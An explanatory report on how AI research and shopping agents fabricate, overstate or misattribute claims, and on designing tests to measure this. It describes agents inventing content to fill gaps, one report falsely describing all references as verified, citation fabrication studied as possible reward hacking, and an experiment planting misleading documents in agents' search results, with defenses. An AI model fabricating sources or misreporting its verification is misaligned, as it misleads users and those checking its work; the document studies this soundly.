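# Overstatement and unsupported claims in AI-generated research and shopping reports, and how to measure them

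## What research and shopping agents produce, and the errors in their reports

A research agent is an AI system that takes a question, plans how to answer it, searches the web repeatedly and writes a long report with citations. Companies often sell these systems as "deep research". A shopping agent searches for products and writes a comparison or recommendation for a buyer. Both run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to generate text, and both make mistakes that a reader can't easily see. Some statements in their reports have no basis anywhere, while others link to a page that doesn't support them or overstate what is on it.

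ChatGPT (OpenAI), Gemini (Google), Claude (Anthropic) and Perplexity all have a research mode, and TWiT.tv's *ChatGPT vs. Gemini vs. Claude vs. Perplexity* (2026) compared the four in October. Google also offers developers a faster agent and a slower, more thorough one, according to The Decoder's *Google launches Deep Research and Deep Research Max agents*. For shopping, ChatGPT has a feature called shopping research, Amazon has Alexa for Shopping and Walmart has Sparky. Two personal assistants, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots, turn a budget and some preferences into a shortlist, according to The Business Times' *Who picked this gift?*

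It is hard to say how many people rely on these reports, because surveys mostly ask about chatbots in general. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, found that about four in ten use chatbots to search for information and that 38% of employed adults use them for tasks at work. An unknown share of that use involves research agents. Surveys about shopping disagree. In a Goldman Sachs survey reported by The Business Times, 58% of Americans said they would use AI tools for holiday shopping in 2026, while *Tech companies want AI to shop for you* (Sataua, 2026) reported a Bank of America survey in which 72% did not plan to. The gap may partly reflect the difference between being willing to use a tool and planning to use it.

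### How a research agent works

The basic machinery is small. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, describe an agent with only three actions: search the web, fetch a page, stop. A search returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, an address and a snippet of text. A fetch returns the content of one page. At every step the agent chooses its next action from the question, its own past actions and whatever came back from them. The material it gathers forms an evidence pool, and when it stops searching it writes the report. In the paper's notation,

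r = f_θ(q, D)

where q is the question, D is the evidence pool, r is the report and f_θ is the language model with its learned parameters θ. The θ matters a lot here. The model brings to the writing everything it absorbed in training, so a sentence in r may come from D or from θ, and nothing on the page distinguishes the two.

Commercial systems add more parts. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one in which a lead agent makes a plan and saves it to memory, because the model loses part of its working text once that text passes 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The lead agent then creates several subagents and gives each a part of the question. Each subagent searches, evaluates the results, searches again to fill gaps, and sends its findings to the lead agent, which combines them and either requests more research or ends the search. Finally,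 a separate citation agent goes through the documents and the report to find where the citations belong.

The lead agent works from its subagents' condensed findings, and links are added after the text is written. Anthropic intends this last step to ensure that every claim is properly attributed. But finding a source for a finished sentence is different from writing a sentence from a source, and errors can enter at any stage.

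The user sees a tidied version of the agent's trajectory, which is the record of its plans, searches, pages read and intermediate notes. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* explains that the system proposes a plan, which the user can edit, and then shows its progress and accepts interruptions. The finished report opens with a table of contents, a section of sources used and an activity history, which shows some of the trajectory.

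### What a shopping agent does differently

A shopping agent also searches and reads, but many of the facts it needs can change within a day, and the right answer depends on who is asking. OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) describes an exchange that starts with clarifying questions about budget, recipient and the features that matter. The agent then looks up prices, availability, reviews, specifications and images. While it works, the buyer can mark products as "Not interested" or "More like this", and a few minutes later receives a guide to the top products and their trade-offs.

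One of OpenAI's sample requests is for a gaming laptop under $1,000 with a screen over 15 inches. A $1,040 laptop is a wrong answer, however well the guide describes it. One product name can also cover several sizes, memory capacities or model years, each with its own price and specifications, so a report can easily list the price of one variant with the features of another.

The information in a shopping report may also be out of date or incomplete. NerdWallet warns that an AI tool may use a cached (stored) copy of a page or only part of it, and that some sites block AI companies' web crawlers. ChatGPT also gets some product data from merchants. OpenAI takes in Shopify's catalog directly and lets other merchants apply to send their own feeds. OpenAI tells buyers that its shopping research may get prices and availability wrong and that they should check the merchant's site.

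### Claims, citations and the ways they go wrong

Most of the examples use two invented sources. One is a trial of 120 adults with mild insomnia, in which those who took magnesium for eight weeks fell asleep 12 minutes sooner on average than those who took a placebo. The other is a shop's page for a cordless vacuum cleaner, the Norvane V3, which lists a weight of 2.6 kg, a price of $249 and a running time of up to 60 minutes on the lowest setting.

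A claim is the smallest statement in a report that someone can check on its own. The sentence "The V3 weighs 2.6 kg and costs $249" contains two claims. A citation is a link or reference to a claim's source.

A claim is supported if a reader of the cited source would agree that the source states or implies it. For example, "In one eight-week trial, magnesium shortened the time people took to fall asleep", with a link to the trial, is supported. A claim is unsupported if the cited source does not back it or if it has no source. "The V3 has a washable filter", with a link to a shop page that doesn't mention filters, is unsupported even if the filter is washable.

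A fabricated source is a cited page, paper or quotation that never existed. For example, the report on magnesium might cite a 2021 paper by "Harlow and Petersen" on sleep in older adults when no such paper exists. Invented references like this have appeared in published consultancy reports.

Misattribution is milder because the agent did retrieve a source that supports the claim. The error is that the report cites a different source, which doesn't. For example, the agent might read both the shop's page and a magazine's test that measured the V3's noise at 68 decibels, then report that figure with a link to the shop.

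An overstatement is based on its source but is broader, more certain, more causal or larger than the source supports. "Magnesium helps people with insomnia fall asleep faster" is too broad if the source is a trial of 120 people with mild insomnia. "The V3 cleans for 60 minutes on a charge" leaves out that the source gives this as "up to" 60 minutes, on the lowest setting. If the magnesium source were a survey in which people who eat more magnesium also sleep better, "magnesium improves sleep" would be a causal claim based only on a correlation.

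Strictly, an overstated claim is also unsupported, since a careful reader of the source would not agree to it as written. Some checkers instead use a middle grade between supported and unsupported. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) scores each pair of a claim and a cited source as 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. Overstatements may well score 0, but so may a sentence whose source covers only half of it, so the number of zeros can't be used as a count of overstatements.

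An omission is relevant evidence that the agent found, or should have found, and left out. For example, the agent might open a second, larger trial in which magnesium made no difference, but not mention it in the report. Checking a report claim by claim doesn't reveal omissions, so a report can mislead even if every sentence has a sound source.

### Supported and true are different things

A claim can be true or false whether or not its source supports it, and all four combinations occur. The table sorts the 100 claims in an invented shopping report, each with one citation, into these combinations.

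| | The cited source supports it | The cited source does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| True | 70 claims. "The V3 weighs 2.6 kg": the shop's page lists that weight, and a kitchen scale agrees. | 15 claims. "The V3 has a washable filter": it does, but the linked page has nothing on filters. |
| False | 10 claims. "The V3 runs for up to 60 minutes on the lowest setting": the page lists that figure, but the battery never lasts beyond 40. | 5 claims. "The V3 has a five-year warranty": the linked page has no warranty terms, and the real warranty is two years. |

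True claims fail a citation check for fairly ordinary reasons. The model may have learned the fact in training and then attached a link that merely looked relevant. The link may lead to a company's home page instead of the page that states the fact, or the shop may have rewritten the page since. These failures matter because a reader who follows the links for the washable filter and the five-year warranty finds no support for either claim, and needs other evidence to learn which one is true.

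A check that only compares each claim with its cited page misses false claims that the agent copied accurately from a source that is wrong, out of date or written to sell something. People who tested early versions of Anthropic's system noticed that it consistently chose content farms (sites that mass-produce pages to rank well in search results) over better sources such as academic PDFs. Anthropic says that adding guidance on source quality to the agent's instructions helped.

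In the invented report, citation accuracy (the share of claim-and-source pairs in which the source supports the claim) is 80%, and 85% of the claims are true. Only 70% of the claims are both supported and true, a figure that can't be calculated from the other two. If a share s of the claims is supported and a share t is true, the share that is both can be anywhere from s + t − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to the smaller of s and t. Here, that range is 65% to 80%.

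"Accuracy" therefore means little unless the reader knows what the grader compared the claims with, and published definitions vary considerably. Anthropic's grading criteria include "factual accuracy", meaning that claims match sources, and "citation accuracy", meaning that the cited sources match the claims. A misattributed claim could pass the first and fail the second, but as worded neither tests whether the sources are right. Fan and colleagues use "factuality" to mean support by the cited source. OpenAI measures "product accuracy", the percentage of products in a response that meet the buyer's requirements. Search Engine Journal reported that on OpenAI's own test of difficult requests, shopping research scored 52% and ordinary ChatGPT search 37%. These scores don't measure how many statements in a buyer's guide are true, because a guide could describe a $1,100 laptop correctly, with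 correct citations, and the laptop would still count as a miss for a buyer with a $1,000 limit.

### Why readers miss these errors

The reports are long. Fan and colleagues collected 100 reports from each of four commercial systems in 2025. The average length was about 9,200 tokens for Gemini, 6,900 for OpenAI, 5,500 for Qwen and 1,200 for Perplexity. An average OpenAI report contained 109 pairs of a claim and a cited source. Checking them all at two minutes a pair would take more than three and a half hours, whereas the agent produced the report in minutes.

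The share of pairs with full support ranged from 55% for Gemini to 71% for OpenAI, so roughly 30 pairs in a typical OpenAI report lacked it. These results need caution because a judge model (a language model that grades another system's output) did the scoring, several of the researchers work for Alibaba, which makes Qwen, and the companies have since updated their systems. The figures give a sense of scale but shouldn't be used as error rates for late 2026. The point about length probably still holds. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2* notes that web search reduces errors without eliminating them, and that the risk of a mistake grows with the length of the text.

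The wording of a report gives readers little help in spotting these errors. A person who is unsure of a fact often writes vaguely about it, and editors learn to look for that, but a language model can write an unsupported sentence as smoothly as one it took straight from a page. Citations can make the errors harder to notice, because a link looks the same after an overstated claim as after a sound one. A reader who clicks on the link for "cleans for 60 minutes on a charge" finds a real page about the right vacuum cleaner, sees the number 60 and has good reason to feel reassured. To catch the error, the reader has to find the exact line and notice the words that the report dropped.

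OpenAI provides citations so that users can verify the information themselves. Some do, at least when shopping. In a 2026 Product.ai study cited by NerdWallet, 43% of US online shoppers had used an AI assistant for product research in the past 90 days, and 86% of those had checked its recommendation against another source before buying. Product.ai is a commerce verification company, so it has an interest in the subject, and shoppers may overstate how carefully they check. Checking a recommendation also takes much less work than checking a report. Shoppers can catch an old price by looking at the retailer's page, but that won't show them a better product that the agent left out.

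## Why agents write more than their evidence supports

When an agent finds nothing on a point, it often writes a confident sentence instead of reporting that it found nothing. Researchers have proposed several causes. One is supported by a mathematical argument and another by a controlled experiment, while the rest are supported only by examples sorted into categories or are asserted without evidence.

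### Training and tests that reward guessing

For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a language model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call a plausible falsehood like this a hallucination. The paper, most of whose authors worked at OpenAI, traces hallucinations to both main stages of a model's training. A peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

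In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns the patterns of a huge body of text. Spelling and grammar recur constantly, so the model learns them well. Birthdays follow no pattern, and a date that appears once or never in the text gives the model little to go on. To put a number on this, Kalai and colleagues compare writing with an easier task, which is to sort statements into valid ones and errors when half of the examples are valid and half are random errors. Any language model can do the sorting if it counts a statement as valid whenever it gives that statement a high enough probability. The paper proves that

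err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, err_iiv is the share of statements that it sorts wrongly, |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid statements and errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. The authors argue that δ is small after pretraining. For birthdays |V|/|E| is small too, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The model's error rate is then at least about twice its sorting error. A related result is easier to apply: if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

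In the second stage, post-training, developers tune the model to follow instructions and give good answers. They could teach it to write "I don't know", but the usual tests work against this. Most give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model with 10% confidence in an answer can expect 0.1 points from guessing and nothing from admitting ignorance, so guessing wins. Now suppose that a wrong answer costs k points. At confidence p, the expected score for answering is

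p − k(1 − p)

which is above zero only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). With a penalty of 3, answering pays only above 75% confidence. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

| Confidence in the answer | No penalty | Wrong answer costs 1 | Wrong answer costs 3 | Wrong answer costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | −1.00 | −4.00 |
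| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.50 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Over a whole test, these differences can change the ranking. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 70 of 100 questions. The first answers "I don't know" to the other 30 and scores 70. The second guesses with 10% confidence, gets about 3 more right and ranks higher with about 73, despite giving about 27 wrong answers. If each wrong answer lost 3 points, the second model would score about −8 and the first would still score 70.

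Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but they think its rubric may still score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer with hallucinations. They propose that tests state the penalty for wrong answers in the question, so that a model can work out when to answer.

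An agent with web search still has an incentive to guess when its search doesn't produce a confident answer. Grading can create a similar incentive in long reports. If a grader awards a point for each expected item and deducts nothing for unsupported ones, adding a doubtful sentence about the V3's filter might raise the score and can't lower it.

### How well the guessing account holds up

The proof shows which answer scores best, but not how training affected a particular model. A company could penalize wrong answers in its own training, regardless of what public tests reward. Kalai and colleagues reply that a model that honestly reports uncertainty would still do worse on most leading benchmarks. The strength of that reply depends on how closely companies train towards those benchmarks, which a proof can't establish.

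Some errors have nothing to do with guessing. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that models repeat common human misconceptions. A model trained on thousands of pages that repeat a falsehood may state it with high confidence, so a penalty for low-confidence answers wouldn't stop it. Kalai and colleagues accept this and treat errors in the training text as a separate cause.

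A more technical objection concerns what the theory counts as a fact. *Innovation* (2026) examines a 2024 precursor by Kalai and Vempala, which counts as a fact any statement that the source of the training documents could produce, whether or not it is true. The 2025 paper separates valid statements from errors, but its proof assumes error-free training text. The paper says that the mistakes in real text should raise error rates.

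If models guess mainly because of incentives, a plain instruction to abstain should help. It did in a 50-question test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026). With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answered none of the questions they should have declined, but they also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. Although the test was small and used old models, the result fits the position in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain.

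The most direct test concerns fabricated citations. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested whether models invent references because training rewards answers that look sourced. This would be a case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for. Naboulsi put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve versions of openly available models, taken from successive stages of training. A third of the questions called for well-known sources, a third called for real but obscure ones, and a third had no correct source.

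Fabrication rose from 4.8% to 56.7% with post-training. Asking for citations also raised fabrication sharply in the post-trained versions but not in the base versions, which had only pretraining. The effect of asking differed by 47.8 percentage points between the two. Asking for citations had a larger effect than asking for a longer answer, by 12.6 points in the preplanned analysis and 28.4 points in a corrected one.

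Naboulsi had also predicted, before collecting any data, that post-training would raise fabrication most where the temptation was greatest. It didn't, even after Naboulsi added three more versions to the sample. Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven", because a model that merely follows an instruction to supply citations would behave in much the same way. Proof would require changing the reward during training and comparing the results. The study is also a single-author preprint that tested models of 8 to 72 billion parameters, which are smaller than the leading commercial ones. The guessing account therefore gives a good reason to expect fabrication, and some of the models' behavior matches it, but no one has yet shown that rewards are the cause.

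### Filling gaps in the report

A report's layout can lead an agent to make unsupported claims. Suppose a shopping guide compares five vacuum cleaners in a table with a column for noise. A magazine's test of one model, the V3, fails to load, and no other page gives its noise level. The agent should enter "Not found", but it writes "70 decibels", which makes the table look complete.

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) describes a case in which Perplexity's agent was asked to review 20 years of work on chemicals that protect carbon steel from corrosion, using statistics from publication databases. The agent planned 13 sub-goals and 11 chapters, then couldn't get into the databases. It kept the plan and filled the chapters with material that the model generated itself. Kimi K2, asked to compare three investors, credited one investor's family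 fund with an audited return of 30.2% a year over two decades, a figure the team considers likely invented because such data are generally not public. Another report described all 24 of its references as verified, although several links were dead or led to records that didn't exist.

These cases come from FINDER, a benchmark of 100 research tasks with 419 checklist items. Its questions come from an older benchmark, DeepResearch Bench, and seven experts expanded them into detailed requests. For example, a one-line question about misinformation became a request for a paper of at least 6,000 words with at least 30 peer-reviewed references. Five language models labeled the failures in about 1,000 reports, and human experts helped reduce the labels to 14 categories, a scheme called DEFT. The table gives the categories in plain words.

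| Stage | What went wrong | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (28.14%) | Misunderstood the request | 10.55% |
| | Analyzed the problem superficially | 11.09% |
| | Covered only part of the problem | 0.90% |
| | Kept to a plan that no longer worked | 5.60% |
| Retrieval (33.10%) | Gathered too little outside information | 16.30% |
| | Failed to use key information it had found | 2.26% |
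| | Combined sources inconsistently | 2.91% |
| | Failed to separate strong sources from weak ones | 2.91% |
| | Didn't verify sources or cross-check data | 8.72% |
| Generation (38.76%) | Padded the text with repetition | 2.51% |
| | Organized the material badly | 2.26% |
| | Missed the required style or format | 10.73% |
| | Drew vague or overconfident conclusions | 4.31% |
| | Fabricated content | 18.95% |

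The percentages are shares of the failures found, so 18.95% isn't the share of reports that contained inventions. Fabrication was the most common failure and insufficient searching the second, and the two tended to occur together, as one would expect if agents invent material to cover gaps. Most systems also cited sources less accurately on the expanded tasks than on the original short questions. The team attributes this to the stricter demands of the new prompts, though the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any single demand.

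The figures probably overstate how often fabrication occurs in everyday use. Several FINDER tasks require work that an agent can't do by searching the web, such as interviewing five to eight industry experts. The agent must either admit that it can't or make something up, and few ordinary requests force that choice.

The labels have problems too. In a sample analysis, Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the five labeling models, labeled two events dated July 2025 as fabrications, calling them "entirely false future events". The paper appeared in December 2025, so the model apparently misjudged the current date and may have marked true statements as invented. Human experts agreed well with another model on which of the three stages a failure belonged to, but that is easier to judge than whether a fact exists or why an agent invented it. The team inferred the causes from the finished reports and usually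 introduced its explanations with "may".

Gaps in an agent's evidence can also arise long before it starts writing. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) found that about 78% of failed runs on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard searches, went wrong while the agent was still choosing a direction. Giving the agent a place to report gaps may help. The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts* said that OpenAI was experimenting with "confessions", separate notes in which a system reports that it made something up or was unsure.

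### Accepting whatever a search returns

An agent can also make mistakes when its search succeeds. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted misleading documents among the pages that research agents could find, and counted how often the documents' false conclusion appeared in the final report.

The researchers took 100 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, wrote one false conclusion for each, and checked against authoritative sources that it was false. A language model then wrote documents supporting these conclusions in four styles (research paper, news article, blog and social media post) and attributed them to institutions of high, medium or low authority. For a task about modeling electric fields around catalysts, the documents described a new but fictitious command in a chemistry program. The command supposedly solved the problem, improved accuracy by at least 17.3%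 and was already used by 92% of research groups. After filtering, 5,933 documents remained. The researchers kept them off the public web and inserted them only into the agents' search results.

The main experiment paired each of two open-source agent frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three language models, for six set-ups in total. A report counted as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed that conclusion, not if it merely mentioned or rejected it. A judge model classified the reports, and its labels matched those of human graders on 99.7% of 300 reports.

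| What the researchers varied | Reports adopting the false conclusion, mean of six set-ups |
|---|---|
| Number of documents | none 0%, one 54.7%, two 59.5%, three 61.0%, four 60.3%, five 58.3% |
| Place in the search results | front 66.2%, spread out 65.5%, back 64.5% |
| Time of arrival | first search 40.5%, later searches 44.2%, just before writing 85.5% |
| Authority of the institution | high 61.0%, medium 57.7%, low 46.2% |
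| Style | research paper 61.0%, blog 53.0%, news 44.0%, post 37.5% |

One document was usually enough to get an agent to adopt a false claim, and extra copies made little difference. The 85.5% comes from a separate test with up to three documents, so it should be compared with the 40.5% for documents that arrived in the first search. When a false claim arrives early, later searches may find sources that contradict or displace it. WebThinker adopted claims from early documents less often than DeerFlow (27.7% against 53.3%), but this advantage disappeared when the documents arrived just before writing.

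The paper also breaks the adoption rate into two factors, the share of tasks in which the agent retrieved at least one planted document and the share of those tasks in which it then adopted the planted conclusion. For WebThinker with the model Intern-S1-Pro, the rate is 72.0% × 76.4% = 55.0%. With Qwen3.5-397B, it is 98.0% × 51.0% = 50.0%. The two totals are close, but the second agent retrieved planted documents far more often and rejected their conclusions far more often. Across the six set-ups, agents that had retrieved a planted document adopted its conclusion between 51% and 81% of the time.

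Before the experiment, five language models with web search, including the three used in the agents, checked each document on its own. The researchers kept only the documents that all five classified as misleading. The agents often used these documents anyway during a long piece of research, so lack of ability doesn't fully explain why they relied on misleading sources.

The researchers also tested Gemini Deep Research, a commercial system. It adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. Low-authority documents had little effect, with a rate of 8%. This test was less natural because the researchers had to supply the documents as local files, and a system might reasonably give more weight to a user's own files than to a web page.

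Zhu and colleagues then tried defenses, on DeerFlow only. Without any, the three models adopted the false conclusion in 60% to 76% of reports.

- An instruction to treat retrieved information as unverified until reliable evidence supports it brought the range down to 37–57%.
- A second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim brought it down to 20–58%.
- The two together gave 15–62%.

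Combining the two defenses worked best for two of the models. For Intern-S1-Pro, it left adoption of the false claim at 62%, slightly worse than either defense alone. The checking agent searched the same pool of pages, including the planted documents, so it could find the false claim again and accept it as confirmation.

This experiment is the strongest evidence for any of the causes, because the researchers controlled what the agents found and had runs without planted documents for comparison. It shows that one plausible page can change a report's conclusion. It doesn't measure how often that happens in practice, which depends on how many such pages an ordinary search returns. A seller's own product page may be one. A citation check would miss the error if the report cites the planted document.

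### Rewards for long, confident reports

The last explanation is that the people and models who grade answers prefer long, complete and confident reports, and that training passes this preference on. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes a strong version of this argument. Human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Developers use these ratings to train a reward model, which picks up the raters' bias. The reward model then scores the language model's answers during post-training, and the language model learns to sound confident. Each step is plausible, but the paper relies on earlier work for the claim about raters.

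In Naboulsi's study, a preference model that could see only surface features of the citations, not whether the sources existed, preferred the output of post-trained models 86% of the time. Holding the number of citations fixed showed that the preference model was rewarding more citations. A grader who counts references without opening them would therefore favor the models that fabricate more. The result doesn't establish how people choose, because the grader was artificial.

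FINDER gives a glimpse of what a more realistic automated grader misses. One of its scores rates reports for comprehensiveness, depth, readability and how well they follow instructions, with no separate mark for whether the facts are right. Kimi K2 scored 48.3 on this measure and OpenAI's o3 Deep Research 46.3. The OPPO team also reports a score S for failures in the writing stage, which it calculates from the number of failures E in 100 tasks as

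S = 100 · cos(E/100 · π/2)

The published scores imply 87 writing failures for Kimi K2 and 71 for o3, yet Kimi K2 got the higher quality rating. These failures include padding and wrong formats as well as fabrication. Gemini had the highest quality rating of all and only 29 failures, so the pattern isn't general. This kind of quality rating can overlook invented content, but these results don't show that such ratings systematically reward it. On this evidence, it is only a conjecture that users prefer overconfident reports, because neither Naboulsi's preference model nor FINDER's quality score measures which report a person would choose.

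## Preparing a test: questions, saved pages and a list of claims

The error rate a test produces depends on the questions, the version of the product and the way the tester counts claims. The tester has to settle these before checking any sources, because mistakes at this stage are hard to fix. If a shop has changed a price since the agent read the page, for instance, a tester without a saved copy can't tell whether the report was right.

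### Choosing the questions

Questions can come from real use, from experts or from people trying to make the agent fail. Only a random sample of real requests gives an estimate of how often errors occur in ordinary use, and that estimate applies only to similar users.

Companies hold most of the records needed for such a sample. Fan and colleagues had access to more than 150,000 requests to Qwen's research agent, of which 37.3% concerned science and technology and 17.2% the economy and business. Their 100 test questions cover the same twelve categories, but the team curated them instead of drawing them at random, so the results don't give an error rate for everyday use.

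Researchers outside the companies can take test questions from public collections of chats. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, found 2,528 requests for commercial advice in two such collections. They put 117 of these, all about physical products, to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews (summaries that appear with some search results). They kept the original wording and spelling, and the median length was eight words. They don't use the questions to estimate how common anything is, because the people in these collections are more interested in technology than the general public and the team removed requests that were very specific or mentioned a place.

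Experts can write questions about matters where mistakes have serious consequences and list what a good report must contain. This is especially useful in fields like medicine and law. The results measure performance on tasks that experts consider important, but the experts' questions may be longer and more precise than most people's requests.

Questions built to provoke errors, such as those in the stress-test set DeepHalluBench, help developers find weaknesses and check whether a new version has fixed them, but they don't measure how often errors occur in ordinary use. If a tester tries 1,000 ordinary questions and keeps only the 20 that an agent gets wrong, the agent will fail the whole test even though it failed on only 2% of the original questions. The test would also be unfair for comparing agents, because a rival with the same 2% failure rate would probably fail on different questions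 and score much better.

### LiveResearchBench, a set written by experts

Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025) spent more than 1,500 hours of human work on the 100 research tasks in *LiveResearchBench*. They began with interviews and a survey about what people would ask a research agent, and used the answers to decide the mix of topics. Experts drafted the questions. Two research agents, one from OpenAI and one from Google, then suggested points that needed clarifying, and the experts rewrote the questions to clarify those points.

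GPT-5 turned each question into a checklist. The checklist for a question about the US market for business AI services had nine items, including whether the report gave the market's size for both 2024 and 2025. Experts reviewed every question and checklist item, and other groups of experts checked the reviews and resolved disagreements. Some questions have a placeholder for the date of the test, so the agent has to look for current information.

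The team tested 17 systems and averaged the scores that two judge models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave their reports. The table shows scores out of 100 for six of the systems. "Consistency" means that a report doesn't contradict itself, and "citations present" means that its factual claims have citations.

| System | Presentation | Consistency | Coverage | Citations present | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
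| Open Deep Research (running on GPT-5) | 81.0 | 71.3 | 65.3 | 77.2 | 73.7 |
| GPT-5 with web search | 71.6 | 68.3 | 83.4 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| Deerflow+ (running on GPT-5) | 78.8 | 69.9 | 61.6 | 81.4 | 72.9 |
| Grok-4 Heavy Deep Research | 75.9 | 59.4 | 89.3 | 64.7 | 72.3 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 62.1 | 63.0 | 75.8 | 64.6 | 66.4 |
| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 71.3 | 64.2 | 85.0 | 30.9 | 62.9 |

No system scored highest on every measure. Grok-4 Heavy covered the most checklist items but had one of the lowest scores for consistency. The top three systems by average score all ran on GPT-5, which had also drafted the checklists and served as a judge. Averaging GPT-5's scores with Gemini's reduces any bias towards its own output but may not remove it. The team also chose settings to get the best results from each system and allowed retries after failed or poor reports, so a user who runs a system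 only once may get a worse report. All of the systems date from 2025, and their makers have since released newer models.

None of these scores shows whether the cited pages support the claims. The team checked that for only three systems, on the two kinds of task that require the most searching. The table gives the average number of errors per report.

| System and task | Dead links | Irrelevant pages | Unsupported claims |
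|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, broad information search | 4.2 | 1.7 | 13.3 |
| Grok-4 Deep Research, broad information search | 6.8 | 6.8 | 33.4 |
| Open Deep Research, broad information search | 5.0 | 5.2 | 19.7 |
| GPT-5, market analysis | 11.1 | 10.1 | 43.8 |
| Grok-4 Deep Research, market analysis | 6.3 | 6.4 | 61.5 |
| Open Deep Research, market analysis | 11.9 | 11.6 | 68.4 |

The last column counts a claim once for every cited source that fails to support it, so one claim with five bad citations adds five errors. The figures are also counts rather than rates, and 68 errors would be far worse among 100 citations than among 500.

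### Questions with no answer or a false premise

A test should include some no-answer questions, such as "What noise level does Norvane state for the V3?" when the company has never published a figure. The right response is to say that there is no answer. The test should also include questions with a false premise, such as "Why did Norvane recall the V3 in 2025?" when there was no recall. A report should correct the mistake, but a bad one may invent a reason for the recall, such as an overheating battery.

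LiveResearchBench instructs its judges to give 0 for any checklist item that the report marks as "Data not found". That makes sense when the data exist, but it would penalize the correct response to a no-answer question. The tester should mix in similar questions that do have answers, since otherwise an agent that always declined would get a perfect score. Before each round, someone has to search again for the missing answers in case they have appeared.

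Once the questions are published, an agent's search can return pages derived from the test, with the answers on them, as *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes. The agent then scores well without doing the research. Keeping some questions private helps, and so does checking the trajectory for pages that discuss the test.

### Running the questions and saving the pages

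One report per question isn't enough. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's research agent the same cybersecurity question ten times and compared every pair of reports. They measured the overlap between two sets, A and B, as

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of items in both sets divided by the number in either. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. For the names of organizations, products, techniques and so on, the median overlap was 0.12. For cited web addresses, it was just over 0.01. A typical report cited 79 addresses, so two such reports would share about two of them. New names kept appearing through the tenth run.

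The study covered one agent and one question, and it counted two web addresses as different even if they led to much the same evidence. It also didn't measure errors, which may vary less than sources do. *TaxoBench* (2026), which tests how well agents find and organize research papers, ran each system three times. Scores varied more when the agents had to search for themselves, but the broad ranking stayed the same. So an average over many questions can be fairly steady even when individual reports vary a lot from run to run.

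Shopping advice varies too. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues repeated their questions, the average overlap between the products recommended from one run to the next was 0.178 for ChatGPT and 0.287 for Gemini. These figures are somewhat too low because the researchers counted different names for the same phone as different products. The tester should decide on the number of runs in advance and count all of them, since keeping only the best report would hide the variation. More runs don't make up for having too few questions.

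Many researchers test through an API, a programming interface that lets software send questions directly to a model. This is convenient, but the answers can differ from those of the product people use. In the shopping study, ChatGPT's website and its API shared 12.0% of the sites they cited for the same question, while two runs on the website shared 26.0%. For Gemini, the figures were 14.8% and 29.8%, so in both cases the difference was larger than the ordinary variation between runs. The researchers couldn't confirm which model the ChatGPT website was using, so the difference may come from the model rather than the API.

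Other studies found similar gaps:

- *Sources of Truth* (2026) put 1,140 mental health prompts to consumer products and to APIs. No citations appeared in 7.3% of the products' answers and 19.8% of the APIs'. One OpenAI model searched the web for only about half of its prompts and answered the rest without sources.
- *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) found that OpenAI's API reproduced ChatGPT's choice of websites better than its choice of exact pages.
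- Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, gave ChatGPT and the API 401 multiple-choice questions on safety and social bias. In some conditions, up to 21% of the questions got inconsistent answers over three runs.

The same risk applies to long research reports, although these studies tested chatbots with web search. A tester can use the API for large, cheap comparisons and then run at least part of the test in the product. The record of each run should include the exact question, date and time, product name, model version if the product shows it, settings, location, language and whether the user was logged in. Personalization and stored conversations can affect an answer, so Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used a fresh, logged-out browser session for each question.

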